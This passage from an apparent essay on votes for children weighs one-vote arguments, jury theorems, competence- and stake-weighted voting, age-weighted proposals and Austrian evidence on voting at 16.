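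The guru greatly changes the calculation. Suppose he is equally likely to back either candidate, and the result will fall within about half a point of 52 or 48. The election is a toss-up, yet a wrong vote now costs society only $1.34. This figure greatly understates the combined effect of his 40,000 followers, though it appears to favor the one-vote argument. Switching one follower's vote is worth $2.68, and multiplying that by 40,000 gives about $107,000. But when the guru changes his mind, he almost always changes the winner, with $100 million at stake.

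Liron and Enoch also report Brennan and Christopher Freiman's point that a vote may have negative value if the voter could be mistaken about which candidate is better. Barnett sets this aside by assuming a well-informed voter. That is reasonable in a paper about whether conscientious adults should vote, but the dispute about children is over whether they would be well informed.

### What a law changes

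Lowering the voting age adds a whole class of voters, so its effect on an election is the difference between the result with all their ballots and the result without them. That difference can be large even when no single ballot is decisive. For example, a candidate who wins by 100,000 votes would have won without any one child's ballot, even if he needed children's votes as a group to win.

Parfit once thought it a mistake in moral arithmetic to ignore the effects of what people do together, but he took this back in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). When a firing squad kills a prisoner, any one soldier could have held his fire and the prisoner would still have died. Parfit came to think that the practical question is always what each person should do, given what she has reason to believe about the others, because groups don't make decisions beyond those their members make.

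That may be the right advice for a 14-year-old in a polling booth. But it doesn't help the one-vote argument, because the predictable effects of the law include every ballot that children will cast under it, and even on Parfit's later view a legislator has to count them all. The legislator is like the engineer in another of Parfit's examples, which Barnett quotes. Each of many parts in many reactors has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day. If the engineer dismisses each part's risk as negligible, there will soon be a disaster.

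Brennan makes a similar comparison in *Polluting The Polls*, arguing that citizens should not contribute to bad government, a public bad, when they gain little from doing so. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm, but governments set exhaust standards because there are millions of cars.

One can argue for counting votes together without being suspicious of voters. Fishkin, who wants 14-year-olds to vote, takes from the election-law scholar Heather Gerken the idea that voting is an "aggregate right". If one district has five times as many people as the next, it is hard to say what any one resident of the larger district has lost, because each resident's chance of changing a result was negligible anyway. The loss is clear only for the residents as a group, who get a fifth as much representation per person as those in the smaller district.

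Fishkin makes an exception for people who have no vote at all, since excluding someone denies her equal citizenship. That harm, like the loss of the vote's symbolic value, is certain, while the effect of one ballot is tiny. But a legislator who counts the harm five million times must also count the effect of five million ballots. The harm of exclusion might still outweigh the ballots' combined effect, depending on how children would vote and how much their standing as equal citizens matters.

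### Five million new voters

According to Weinstock, Canada had about 27 million eligible voters in 2019, about five million children and teenagers between six and 18, and 4.4 million people over 70. The children and teenagers would have made up roughly 15 percent of an electorate that included them. If everybody votes in a two-candidate election and the adults split 51 to 49, the adults' favorite leads by 540,000 votes.

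If every child votes by tossing a coin, the random errors largely cancel and the five million votes divide almost evenly. Typically one candidate gets about 2,200 more of them than the other. The gap would have to be some 240 times that to overturn the adults' choice, which practically never happens. Even if the adults' favorite led by only 5,000 votes, the children's votes would change the winner about once in 80 elections.

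Now suppose the children lean toward the other candidate, who needs just over 55.4 percent of their votes to make up 540,000. If a misleading video persuades about one child in nine to vote for that candidate and the rest vote at random, the video changes the result.

Where children's errors come from matters more than how easily they are led. Five million children who each copy a different person do much less damage than 540,000 who all copy the same one. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe objects to votes for children because parents rightly shape their children's values and would in effect have extra votes. Weinstock replies that people once used a similar argument against votes for women, and that other people influence everyone's choices. Also, if every child copies her parents, and parents split as other adults do, the children also divide 51 to 49 and the result stays the same.

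According to Weinstock, Rehfeld thinks that children's shared errors would also be hard to correct. Weinstock replies in part that he doubts voting differently is an error. Children might favor long-term policies more than adults do, or short-term ones, and he asks which of those would be the mistake. Canada's western provinces give nearly all their seats to the Conservatives, so the Liberals would gain enormously if those provinces seceded, but nobody thinks this makes the westerners' votes an error. This is a good answer to anyone who takes a change in the result as proof of harm. But children could still share a real error, such as believing a false claim about what a candidate would do.

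His other reply is that the damage would be limited. He supposes that 70 percent of the new voters back the same party, which would make them more united than any present group, and estimates that the party would gain about 10 percent of the vote. In the two-candidate example the gain is smaller, because the candidate who lost among adults already had 49 percent of their votes, but it raises him to 52.3 percent and he wins. A bloc of that size and unity could overturn any adult majority up to 53.7 percent, which includes most close elections.

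Weinstock is more convincing about what would happen after the votes were counted. Canadians vote for parties, not directly for policies, and a party that abandoned its existing supporters to please 15 percent of the electorate would lose more than it gained. Under first-past-the-post voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat, a children's party would have little success, much as Green parties struggle now. Under proportional representation, it might win about a tenth of the seats if two-thirds of the children backed it. It could then join a government as a junior partner, but it would have to compromise. So children's shared errors could decide which of two established parties governs, but they would have much less effect on what either party offers.

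Parties can't soften a referendum in this way, because the voters choose the policy themselves. This is awkward for supporters of children's votes, since the argument from children's long futures is strongest for a single lasting decision. Weinstock mentions Runciman's prediction that pressure for referendums will grow, but thinks people will still mostly vote for parties.

A legislator doesn't know beforehand how the adults will split, so she has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the million-voter example, with A as the better candidate, also includes 185,000 children, the same proportion as in Canada. If 45 percent of them vote for A, each child's vote costs society $88 on average. Together, their votes cost $18 million on average and change the winner to the worse candidate about 18 times in 100. If 55 percent of them vote for A, they change the winner to A about 14 times in 100.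 In the 45 percent case, adding up the single votes gives about $16 million, close to the actual $18 million, because the forecast has one broad peak. In the guru example, the same method was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

### Being on the winning side

Social choice theory, which studies how a group turns its members' choices into one decision, has another way to compare one vote with many. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose measured a voter's power by how much more than half the time she ends up on the winning side. Suppose that everyone votes by tossing a coin and that the number of voters is odd. Then

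P(she is on the winning side) = ½ + ½ × P(her vote is decisive)

If the other voters split evenly, a voter who chooses by coin flip decides the result and is certain to be on the winning side. Otherwise the others have already settled the result, and her vote matches it half the time.

With a million other voters, a girl's vote is decisive 1 time in 1,250, so having it raises the chance that her favorite wins from 50 percent to 50.04 percent.

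A group that always votes together does far better. A bloc of 100 is on the winning side 54 percent of the time, a bloc of 1,000 is 84 percent of the time, and a bloc of 2,000 is nearly 98 percent of the time. Xia proved a more general result for elections with three or more candidates under many voting rules. He showed that when votes are random, the chance that a coalition of B voters can change the winner grows in proportion to B/√n, where n is the number of voters, until the coalition is about as large as √n.

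Real electorates are less finely balanced than a million voters tossing coins. If the forecast is even but has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a bloc needs 40,000 members to have the same effect as 1,000 would among the coin-tossers. That is still a small fraction of the children in most countries. A 14-year-old could gain a good deal from the votes of others who want what she wants, even though her own vote gains her almost nothing.

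### When more voters make better decisions

Condorcet's jury theorem is about whether the majority is right, which is different from whether a given voter is on the winning side. It comes from the same 1785 work in which he remarked on how little one vote counts. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives a version of the theorem in which one of two options is better and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, which is more than one half but less than one. A larger odd number of voters is then always more likely to reach the right majority decision than a smaller odd number, and the chance of a right decision approaches certainty as the number grows.

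Cook's claim that child voters need only do better than chance rests on a theorem that assumes all voters are equally competent. Suppose three adults are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

Now two children join the three adults, each child right 52 percent of the time. They change the result only when the adults split two to one and both children side with the minority. The probability that two adults are right and the children overturn their decision is 0.432 × 0.48 × 0.48, or about 10 percent. The probability that only one adult is right and the children correct the decision is 0.288 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 8 percent. The majority of five is right 62.6 percent of the time, 2.2 points less than the adults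 alone, even though each child does better than chance. To help, each child would have to be right a little more than 55 percent of the time.

The loss in accuracy from including children shrinks as the electorate grows. With 99 adults and 66 children, the majority is right about 96.1 percent of the time, against 97.8 percent for the adults alone. With 999 adults and 666 children, the majority is wrong in fewer than one in ten million elections. In a large group, the adults' lead for the better option is nearly always too big for the children's less reliable votes to overturn, and because children do slightly better than chance, their votes tend to add to that lead. So Cook is nearly right about a national election, provided that voters' errors are independent.

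It is very doubtful that children's errors would be independent. Suppose that Canadian adults always split 51 to 49 for the better candidate, and that children are right 52 percent of the time on average but all follow the same campaign. In half of elections the campaign is honest and 70 percent of children choose well, and in the other half it is misleading and only 34 percent do. If their errors were independent, the better candidate would almost always win. With the shared campaign, the worse candidate wins half the time, although the average child is right just as often.

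Adults make shared errors too. Liron and Enoch call independence highly implausible for voters in general, and think it may be what ruins the coin-toss model that Brennan used to show that votes are worthless. Anyone who rejects Brennan's assumption of independence can't consistently accept Cook's. But if adults also make shared errors, children may sometimes correct them. If a scandal based on a lie moves the adults to 51 to 49 for the worse candidate, and 56 percent of the children don't believe it, the children's votes elect the better candidate. Whether children would do this more often than they would spoil a good result depends on how young people vote.

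### Votes weighted by competence

A group whose members differ in ability can do better than a plain majority vote by giving different members different weights. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that, when errors are independent and both options seem equally good beforehand, the best weight for a voter with competence p is

ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose someone has no idea which of two options is better and learns that a voter who is right 60 percent of the time supports the first one. The odds in its favor go from even to 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Another such supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5, and an equally accurate opponent divides them by 1.5. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the right weight for each vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right.

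An adult's vote gets a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and a child's gets ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, so a child's vote should count for about a fifth of an adult's. When the three adults split two to one, the majority leads by 0.41, and the two children's combined weight of 0.16 can't overturn it. The group is again right 64.8 percent of the time. The children's votes would matter only if the adults tied, as could happen with four adults.

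The one seventh of a vote that Rehfeld gives a 12-year-old can be read the same way. If adults are right 60 percent of the time, one seventh is the best weight for a child who is right 51.4 percent of the time. No one has measured anything like this for 12-year-olds or adults.

The formula has some unwelcome consequences. Someone who votes by coin toss gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative one, so the group should count her vote for the other side. An adult who is right 90 percent of the time should have more than five times as many votes as one who is right 60 percent of the time, which leads directly to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. The formula also fails when voters share errors. If two children always vote alike, the second child's vote adds no information, so the two should share one small weight.

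These results also assume that one option is better for everyone. That assumption fits Fishkin's view that every voter should choose what is best for the whole community, but it doesn't fit an election in which the old want higher pensions, the young want lower taxes, and each side votes accurately for what it wants.

### Leaving the choice to people who know

If children's votes can make a good decision worse, an uninformed child might do better to leave the choice to others. In 1996 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse. For example, a father knows which of two candidates is better for the family, and his daughter has no idea. If she abstains, his vote elects the better one. If she votes by tossing a coin, half the time she agrees with him and changes nothing. The other half of the time she causes a tie, and a tie elects the worse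 candidate half the time, so the worse candidate wins one time in four.

In the million-voter example, a coin-tosser's vote did no harm on average because the worse candidate was about as likely to be one vote ahead as one vote behind. Her vote was therefore as likely to correct a bad result as to spoil a good one. The father never puts the worse candidate ahead, so she has no bad result to correct. The curse is strongest when the other voters are well informed and want the same thing as the person deciding whether to vote.

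An uninformed vote can also help. Suppose the girl's grandmother always votes for the same party, whoever its candidate is. If the girl abstains, her father and grandmother tie whenever the other party has the better candidate. If the girl always votes against her grandmother, their votes cancel and her father decides alone, so she helps the family without knowing anything about the candidates. This gives some support to Runciman's wish to balance older voters with younger ones, but only if the older voters' choices are fixed and the people in the middle can tell which candidate is better.

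The curse gives a badly informed voter a reason to abstain, whether that voter is a child or an adult who hasn't followed the campaign. For a legislator, it is a reason to make voting optional for the young, as Brazil does. It is a reason to exclude them only if badly informed children would vote anyway, as many badly informed adults do.

### Voting twice

If a ballot is harmless because it almost never changes the result, a second ballot from the same person is harmless too, so the one-vote argument would also justify letting anyone vote twice. The argument is stronger for some second ballots than for a child's first. In the million-voter example, a well-informed woman who voted again for the better candidate would do other people $880 worth of good on average.

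A second ballot cast by one careful adult would be worth $880, but no country lets her cast it for that reason. If the law gave every voter a second ballot, and everyone used it as they used the first, every candidate's total would double and the same one would win, so the rule would be worth nothing. The same problem arises with taking votes away. Removing one careful adult from the electoral register would almost never change a result, although removing everyone in her town might.

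Most people object to the woman's second ballot because it gives her twice the say of anybody else. That objection doesn't depend on the chance of a tie, and neither does the view that children are owed an equal say.

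## Whether voting power should follow stakes

Giving everyone an equal vote can lead to poor decisions when some voters have much more at stake than others. Suppose a village of 60 adults and 40 pupils votes on a school bus. The bus would be worth £3 a week to each pupil and would cost each adult £1 a week in tax. Everyone votes in their own interest. If only the adults can vote, they reject the bus by 60 votes to none. If the pupils can vote too, the bus still loses by 60 votes to 40, even though it would be worth £120 a week to the pupils and cost the adults £60.

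Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", which would give each pupil more votes on the bus than each adult. By a stake they mean an effect on how well someone's life goes, not only on her money. Merely feeling strongly about an issue doesn't give anyone extra power. They think we already follow this principle in many settings. For example, you alone decide what to believe, because only you have a stake in it, and the residents of a town run its affairs. The principle also leads them to want some kind of world government, since many decisions now have effects all over the world.

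They reject the common view that equal respect always requires equal power. They think equal power is disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because it lets people with little to lose overrule people with a great deal to lose. They add that people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them. They also have an argument about results, which rests on a short theorem.

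### The theorem

Let u(x) and u(y) measure how well options x and y serve a person's interests. Her weight in a vote between x and y is the size of the difference, |u(x) − u(y)|. If each person votes for the option that serves her better, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total benefit.

To prove it, look at x's lead over y. Someone who does better under x adds u(x) − u(y) to the lead. Someone who does better under y votes the other way with weight u(y) − u(x), which cuts the lead by that amount, and this is the same as adding u(x) − u(y) to it. So everyone adds u(x) − u(y) to the lead, whichever way she votes, and

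votes for x − votes for y = (sum of everyone's u(x)) − (sum of everyone's u(y))

The left side is positive exactly when the right side is, so x wins exactly when its total benefit is larger.

In the village, each pupil gets a weight of 3 and each adult a weight of 1. The bus wins by 120 to 60, and the margin of 60 equals the village's net gain in pounds.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the theorem in a more general form that can favor the worst-off and has the same proof. Before comparing the options, they apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a logarithm, to each person's u. With a logarithm, an extra £1,000 for someone who has £10,000 counts as much as an extra £10,000 for someone who has £100,000.

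The weights also prevent the Condorcet paradox, a failure of majority voting. Suppose three equally large groups must choose what to build on an empty site, and the numbers are what each option is worth to each group.

| Group | Playground | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Students | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Retired drivers | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 4 |

With equal votes, the playground beats the library by two groups to one, the library beats the car park, and the car park beats the playground. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. With weighted votes, the library beats the playground by 5 to 3 and the car park by 8 to 3, and the playground beats the car park by 5 to 2. Each lead is the difference between two totals in the bottom row, so the results can't form a cycle.

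Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who knew everyone's stakes would still need a vote, because the size of a person's stake does not show which option that person prefers. A council can know that a bus timetable matters a great deal to pupils without knowing which timetable they want.

### What the theorem leaves open

Each weight applies to one pair of options. The families have a weight of 1 when the village chooses between the playground and the library, and a weight of 5 when it chooses between the playground and the car park. So the theorem doesn't give any person or age group a single weight for every decision. In the earlier example of an eight-year-old girl and a man in his seventies, her stake was about twelve times his on carbon emissions but only a fifth of his on pensions. If two parties had the same climate policy but disagreed about pensions, he should have the heavier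 vote.

The weights in a general election would therefore depend on what the parties promised. A party that pledged to abolish the state pension would increase the weight of every pensioner, most of whom would vote against it. Members of a small minority that both main parties ignore would fare equally badly under either, so they would seem to have no stake and no vote. Defenders of the principle can measure stakes against every policy the parties could have offered, but somebody then has to decide which policies to include.

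The theorem also assumes that people vote for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it does little harm if some vote for the common good, and they are right if those voters can tell which option serves it, since they then add weight to the better side. But these voters often disagree about the common good. Suppose that five villagers all want what is best for the village and that each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. With equal votes, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If one villager has so much at stake that her weight exceeds the other four combined, she decides alone, and the decision is right only 60 percent of the time. Her larger stake does not improve her judgment, so in this case the weights should follow competence, if anything.

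People can also mistake their own interests, which is the usual worry about children. If 11 of the 40 pupils misread the proposal and vote against the bus, the proposal loses 93 to 87, even with the weights.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that a person's voting weight is different from her chance of deciding the result. If one voter has one vote and three others have two each, two of those three must always agree, and their four votes beat the other three. The voter with one vote can never change the result. In a large electorate, a ballot with three times the weight is about three times as likely to be decisive, so the difference hardly matters. In the earlier million-voter example, a triple vote would raise a girl's chance of changing the winner from 1 in 114,000 to about 1 in 38,000.

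An equal vote sometimes gets close to the weighted result because people with little at stake stay at home. If 21 of the village's 60 adults didn't vote, the bus would win by 40 to 39. For anyone who thinks voting power should follow stakes, this is an argument against compulsory voting. But voluntary voting doesn't help children who have no vote.

### Weighting votes by age

Proposals to weight votes by age are older than the theorem. In 1970 Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in San Diego, suggested in *The New Republic* that everyone should lose the vote at 70 or on retirement, whichever came first. He was tired of the conservative retirees moving to southern California, and he wrote that old people wouldn't have to live with the politicians they elected.

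The Belgian philosopher Van Parijs (1998) took up the idea for a different reason in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*. He treats democracy as a tool for achieving justice, which he thinks requires each generation to leave the next at least as well off as itself. He feared that ageing electorates wouldn't do this. In Belgium, the median age of eligible voters was about 41 in 1980 and 45 when he wrote, and forecasters expected it to reach 56 by 2050.

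Van Parijs considered at least seven ways to shift power toward the young. One was to take the vote from the old, though he did not find it the most promising. Another, proposed by the economist Friedrich Hayek, would have people vote for the legislature only once, in the year they turned 40. A third would give each voter one extra vote for every full quarter-century she could still expect to live. Based on American life expectancies from the 1990s, she would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

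Van Parijs saw that this last scheme would favor groups that live longer. Women would keep their extra votes for longer than men. Educated people would also get more votes, much as John Stuart Mill wanted, though for a different reason. The average Black American man could expect fewer than 50 more years of life by the time he was 18, so he would never have three votes. Van Parijs found this unacceptable because it would punish people for the disadvantages that shorten their lives. To fix this, he would reduce everyone's votes at the same ages, whatever their sex, race or education.

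In 2019 the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill suggested a steeper scale, in the hope of making politics less short-sighted. A vote from someone aged 18 to 27 would count six times as much as a vote from someone aged 68 or over, a vote from someone aged 28 to 37 five times as much, and so on down.

Van Parijs raised a doubt that also applies to MacAskill's scale. Old people have less to lose from environmental damage, but they also gain less from the way of life that causes it, so they may judge the interests of distant generations more impartially. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on abandoning nuclear power, support was 64 percent among voters aged 18 to 29, 32 percent among those in their fifties and 46 percent among the over-60s. One referendum is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the British survey in which younger adults were no more patient than old ones.

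MacAskill and Van Parijs both wanted better policies. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, reaches similar voting weights without claiming that they would improve policy. Angell starts from two principles that political theorists use to decide who should have a vote. Under the all-affected principle, a person should have a say in a decision if it affects her interests. Under the all-subjected principle, she should have a say if she has to obey the result. Angell argues that people can be affected or subjected to different degrees, and that the size of their say should vary accordingly.

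Most theorists think that matching voting power to stakes makes no difference in a general election, because a parliament deals with nearly everything and people's interests are so entangled that its decisions affect everyone about equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey agree, so they accept equal votes in general elections. Angell replies that a parliament affects people equally only if they all live through its term, and some will die before it ends. That alone would reduce the votes only of people close to death. But laws outlast the parliaments that pass them, and later parliaments find them hard to undo. A vote like the Brexit referendum limits what governments can do for decades, so a voter who will live through many more parliaments has more at stake in the current one.

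Angell leaves open how quickly voting power should fall with age, because nobody has measured how long the effects of an election last. If later governments undo 3 percent of a parliament's work each year, the eight-year-old girl has about 2.9 times as much at stake as the man in his seventies. At 10 percent a year, she has 1.4 times as much, and at 20 percent only 1.07 times, which hardly justifies giving her more voting power.

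The argument from being subject to the law is similar. Many theorists think that a state limits people's autonomy by making them obey, and that it owes them a vote in return. Angell adds that the state owes more to those who will be obeying for longer. A critic could reply that on any given day a law binds a man of 80 as much as a girl of 15, and that the girl will have many more elections to change it.

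### Who sets the weights

Angell and Huseby defended stake-weighted votes in an earlier paper, *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), but disagreed with Brighouse and Fleurbaey about how to set the weights. Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which would greatly help a different person and slightly harm the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each proposal benefits one person by 3 and harms the others by 1 each, all three pass with weighted votes, and everyone ends up better off by 1. Angell and Huseby want to weight votes separately for each decision, so that people have control over the things that shape their lives.

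Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead measure stakes by a theory of social justice, so that the worst-off could count for more. Angell and Huseby object that a poor man might use his extra weight to elect someone whose policies make him poorer, and would then get still more weight at the next election. They also object that someone slightly worse off than justice requires, but barely affected by a decision, would outweigh a person whose whole future depends on it. This second objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because the theorem's weights depend on the difference a decision makes to each person. Someone barely affected would get very little weight unless the rule favored the worst-off to an extreme degree.

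Their best objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and settling such disagreements is one of the main purposes of voting. If officials build one theory of justice into the weights, they decide part of the question before anyone has voted. A socialist and a libertarian would each have good reason to reject weights the other had drawn up.

But Angell and Huseby's own rule also needs someone to set the weights, and that person would have to know which of a voter's interests a decision affects, by how much, and how important each interest is to her. They concede in passing that collecting this information might invade people's privacy. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes to get a larger vote, and a government would have a reason to find large stakes among its own supporters.

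Age has an advantage here because a birth certificate is hard to fake and no official has to judge how much anyone cares. But age is a less accurate measure of stakes. In the village, every pupil who rides the bus has a large stake and a pupil who lives next door to the school has none, yet a weight based on age would treat them alike.

### Equal over a whole life

Weighting votes by age can be defended in a way that weighting them by sex or race can't, because everyone starts young and most people grow old. A man whose vote shrinks at 60 once had the larger vote, whereas a woman given half a vote because of her sex would have half a vote all her life. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, published the argument that a rule treating old people differently affects everyone equally in the end, as long as the government phases it in correctly.

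MacAskill's scale would be hard to phase in. If it took effect tomorrow, a 70-year-old woman's vote would count a sixth as much as a 20-year-old's, although she had no extra weight when she was 20. To avoid this, a country could apply the scale only to people born after a certain date, but then for half a century the young would outweigh older voters who had never had the larger vote. Or it could wait until everyone under the old rule had died, which would take about eighty years.

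Lives also differ in length. Suppose one woman dies at 48 and another at 83, and count one unit for each year in which a person has one ordinary vote. With equal votes from the age of 18, the first woman gets 30 units and the second gets 65, 2.2 times as many. On MacAskill's scale they get 150 and 215, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Weighting by age makes the lifetime totals more equal because it gives people most of their voting power before many of them have died.

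Angell uses a neater example to show that people can have equal votes over a lifetime even if each person's votes shrink with age. Art and Bart are the same age, and each gets 100 votes to last a lifetime. Art lives through five elections and Bart through four, and each man's votes shrink in step with the number of elections he has left.

| Election | Art's votes | Bart's votes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33.3 | 40 |
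| Second | 26.7 | 30 |
| Third | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | 13.3 | 10 |
| Fifth | 6.7 | dead |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could run this system without knowing when each man would die. A deeper problem is that Bart has more votes than Art in the first election, although Art will live with the result for longer. The principle that power should follow stakes would give Art the larger vote then. Lifetime equality and proportionality both imply that a person's vote should shrink as he ages, but they have different implications for people of the same age who will live for different lengths of time.

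Angell and Huseby would give up lifetime equality. They criticize the philosophers Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who want everyone to have the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with people in Australia, so both have an interest in its border rules. Because France is the more powerful country, equalizing their total power would give Albert a smaller vote in Australia than Brita. That does seem unfair to Albert, since the rules affect them both in the same way.

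The lifetime argument can also be used against children's votes. If it's fair to give an old man less power because he had more before, it may be fair to give a child none because she will have some later. Supporters of children's votes can answer that she may have to live for 75 years with a decision made before she could vote. But that answer relies on her larger stake, and doesn't show that equality over a lifetime is enough.

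### Votes and equal standing

In Bowman's (2022) collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, the philosopher Axel Gosseries asks whether old people's votes should count for less. He finds two arguments worth taking seriously but shows that they conflict.

One argument for reducing old people's voting power compares them with citizens who have moved abroad. Many countries give emigrants less voting power, and one justification is that decisions at home will affect them less. Old people also have a shorter future in the country. The other argument is that people who die young never get as many votes as people who live long, so the young should have heavier votes while they can use them. But the first argument gives people less power if they have a short future, while the second gives them more to make up for it. Gosseries thinks that anybody who wants to reduce old people's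 votes has to choose between the two arguments.

He prefers the argument about emigrants, but has reservations. Unlike most emigrants, people with only ten years left did not choose their situation. Old people already have reason to feel shut out, for example when they live out their lives in care homes, and he fears that giving their votes less weight would damage their self-respect.

Gosseries would take that risk only if old and young people voted very differently, and only if the difference came from their generation rather than their age. Suppose that young people prefer pensions that depend on how much they save, that old people prefer guaranteed pensions, and that everyone changes her mind at about 50. Today's old voters are then a better guide than today's young voters to what the young will want when they retire. Giving the young more weight would produce pensions that they later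 regretted. Extra weight for the young would make more sense if each generation kept its opinions for life.

Angell replies that equal votes may hurt the self-respect of the young, who have no more say than people with much less at stake. This reply is more convincing for a 15-year-old, who usually has no vote, than for a woman of 25. She may find it unfair that a man of 85 has as much say as she does, but nobody has told her that she counts for less. Angell also thinks the public could learn that a smaller vote doesn't make anyone inferior, and that unequal power isn't insulting if the reason for it respects everybody equally.

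The case for weighting votes by stakes has to convince the people whose votes would count for less. If economists disagree about whether a man's stake is two-thirds or nine-tenths of a young woman's, he can reasonably suspect that the people who set his weight wanted votes like his to count for less. Equal votes don't depend on any such estimate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar argument about people's ability to recognize their own and others' interests. Adults differ in this ability, but there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them, and a low ranking would hurt. So Brighouse and Fleurbaey give everyone above a threshold the same power. The same caution seems to apply to ranking adults by how much of a future they have.

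### What children could claim

Under the proportionality principle, everyone with a stake should have some power, so children have a strong claim to a share, but it's less clear that they should have a ballot. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's plan for trustees, a 14-year-old whom they judged half competent would have half a vote in a general election, where they think stakes are roughly equal. Even if her stake were three times an adult's, she would cast only one and a half of her three votes, and her trustees would cast the rest.

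They also defend an age limit, arguing that a child runs a greater risk by getting some rights too early than too late. That may be true of the right to sign a contract or leave school, but it is doubtful for the vote, since a child's mistaken ballot costs that child a fraction of a cent. The risk that matters is that many children could vote badly together and harm everyone else.

Angell sets the threshold at the ability to live an autonomous life, which many 15-year-olds have, and then gives the youngest voters the heaviest votes. On the day she qualified, a girl would go from having no vote to having a heavier vote than any adult. If equal votes are unfair because they ignore how much a decision affects people, it is odd to give no vote to the people it affects for longest. Angell can reply that nobody can exercise autonomy by voting until she has some, but younger children would still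 have a large stake and no one to represent it.

The case for giving people with more at stake a larger vote is strongest in a referendum on one lasting issue. There are only two options, so the weights need only one comparison, and the decision may be hard to reverse. Even then, officials would have to agree on how much each age group stood to gain or lose, usually during a campaign about that question. In a general election, the principle that voting power should follow stakes gives competent children good grounds for an ordinary vote, but giving them a larger one would depend on guesses about how long laws last.

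### People not yet born

If a long future gives people a claim to voting power, the unborn have one too, since a child born next year will have an even longer future than one alive today. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, or about sixteen for every person now alive.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, also writing in Bowman's collection, worked out what would happen if the unborn could vote. He gives each possible future person a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight equal to the person's stake. If a good life is better for a person than never existing, then a person who would exist under only one option has the whole value of her life at stake. Adding up the votes then ranks the options by the total well-being of everyone who would ever live under them.

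Suppose one policy leads to a future with 10 billion people whose lives are worth 100 each, and another to a future with 2,000 billion people whose lives are worth only 1 each. The angels cast 1,000 billion votes for the first future and 2,000 billion for the second, so the second wins by two to one even though its people have lives barely worth living. If each of the 8 billion people now alive would lose 50 under the second policy, their votes raise the first future's total to 1,400 billion, which is still too few to win. Parfit first described this kind of result and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius notes that one can treat it as a disproof of his voting scheme or as a new reason to accept the conclusion.

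Some philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for a person than not existing. On this view, an angel has no reason to vote if the person it represents would exist under only one option. A large change in policy affects when and with whom people have children, so after a few generations almost everyone born is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Nearly all the angels would then abstain, and the living would decide, even on policies that would make life miserable in the year 2300.

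Neither difficulty arises for a child who is already alive. She exists whichever option wins, and a country knows how many children it has. So someone can accept that a ten-year-old's stake entitles her to a vote without having to give votes to billions of people who may never exist.

The unborn may still have a claim to another kind of representation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave their interests to the whole electorate. They argue that assuming voters don't care about later generations would insult them, and that building a country's institutions on that assumption might make it true. Van Parijs considers appointing a guardian for the young and the unborn, who would have no votes but whom the government would have to hear before any decision with large and irreversible effects. He thinks the guardian could still do some good by producing expert evidence against voters' convenient beliefs,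 such as that the pension system can pay for itself forever.

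## How young people vote where they are allowed to

Both sides in the dispute over children's votes have mostly guessed how children would use them. Researchers can check some of these guesses against evidence from 16- and 17-year-olds, who have been able to vote in all Austrian elections since 2007 and in some elections in Scotland, Norway and Germany.

### Whether the young choose worse

Researchers judge a vote by how close the voter stands to the party she picks, because people disagree about which party is better. In *Voting at 16*, Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012) asked Austrians to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). A girl at 4 who votes for a party at 6 has a distance of 2, and a smaller distance counts as a better vote. The researchers measured the distance twice, first using the voter's own placement of her party and then using experts' placement.

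In a survey of 805 people just before the 2009 European Parliament election, 263 were aged 16 to 25. Younger voters' views were slightly further from their parties' positions than older voters' views were, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On European integration, younger voters were slightly closer to their parties. Only some of the 263 were 16 or 17, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

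The under-18s did somewhat worse on the study's one test of political knowledge, a question about whether the Social Democrats stood to the left of three rival parties. They were about as interested in politics as people in their twenties but less sure that they would vote. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their chance of voting at 5.9 on average, against 7.4 among people over 30. The gap between these two groups was 1.24 points among people with similar backgrounds and attitudes, and 1.10 among those who were also alike in knowledge, interest and political activity, so differences in these last three factors explain little of it.

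Austrian teenagers already had the vote, so the study avoids the weakness that Peto saw in Chan and Clayton's British one.

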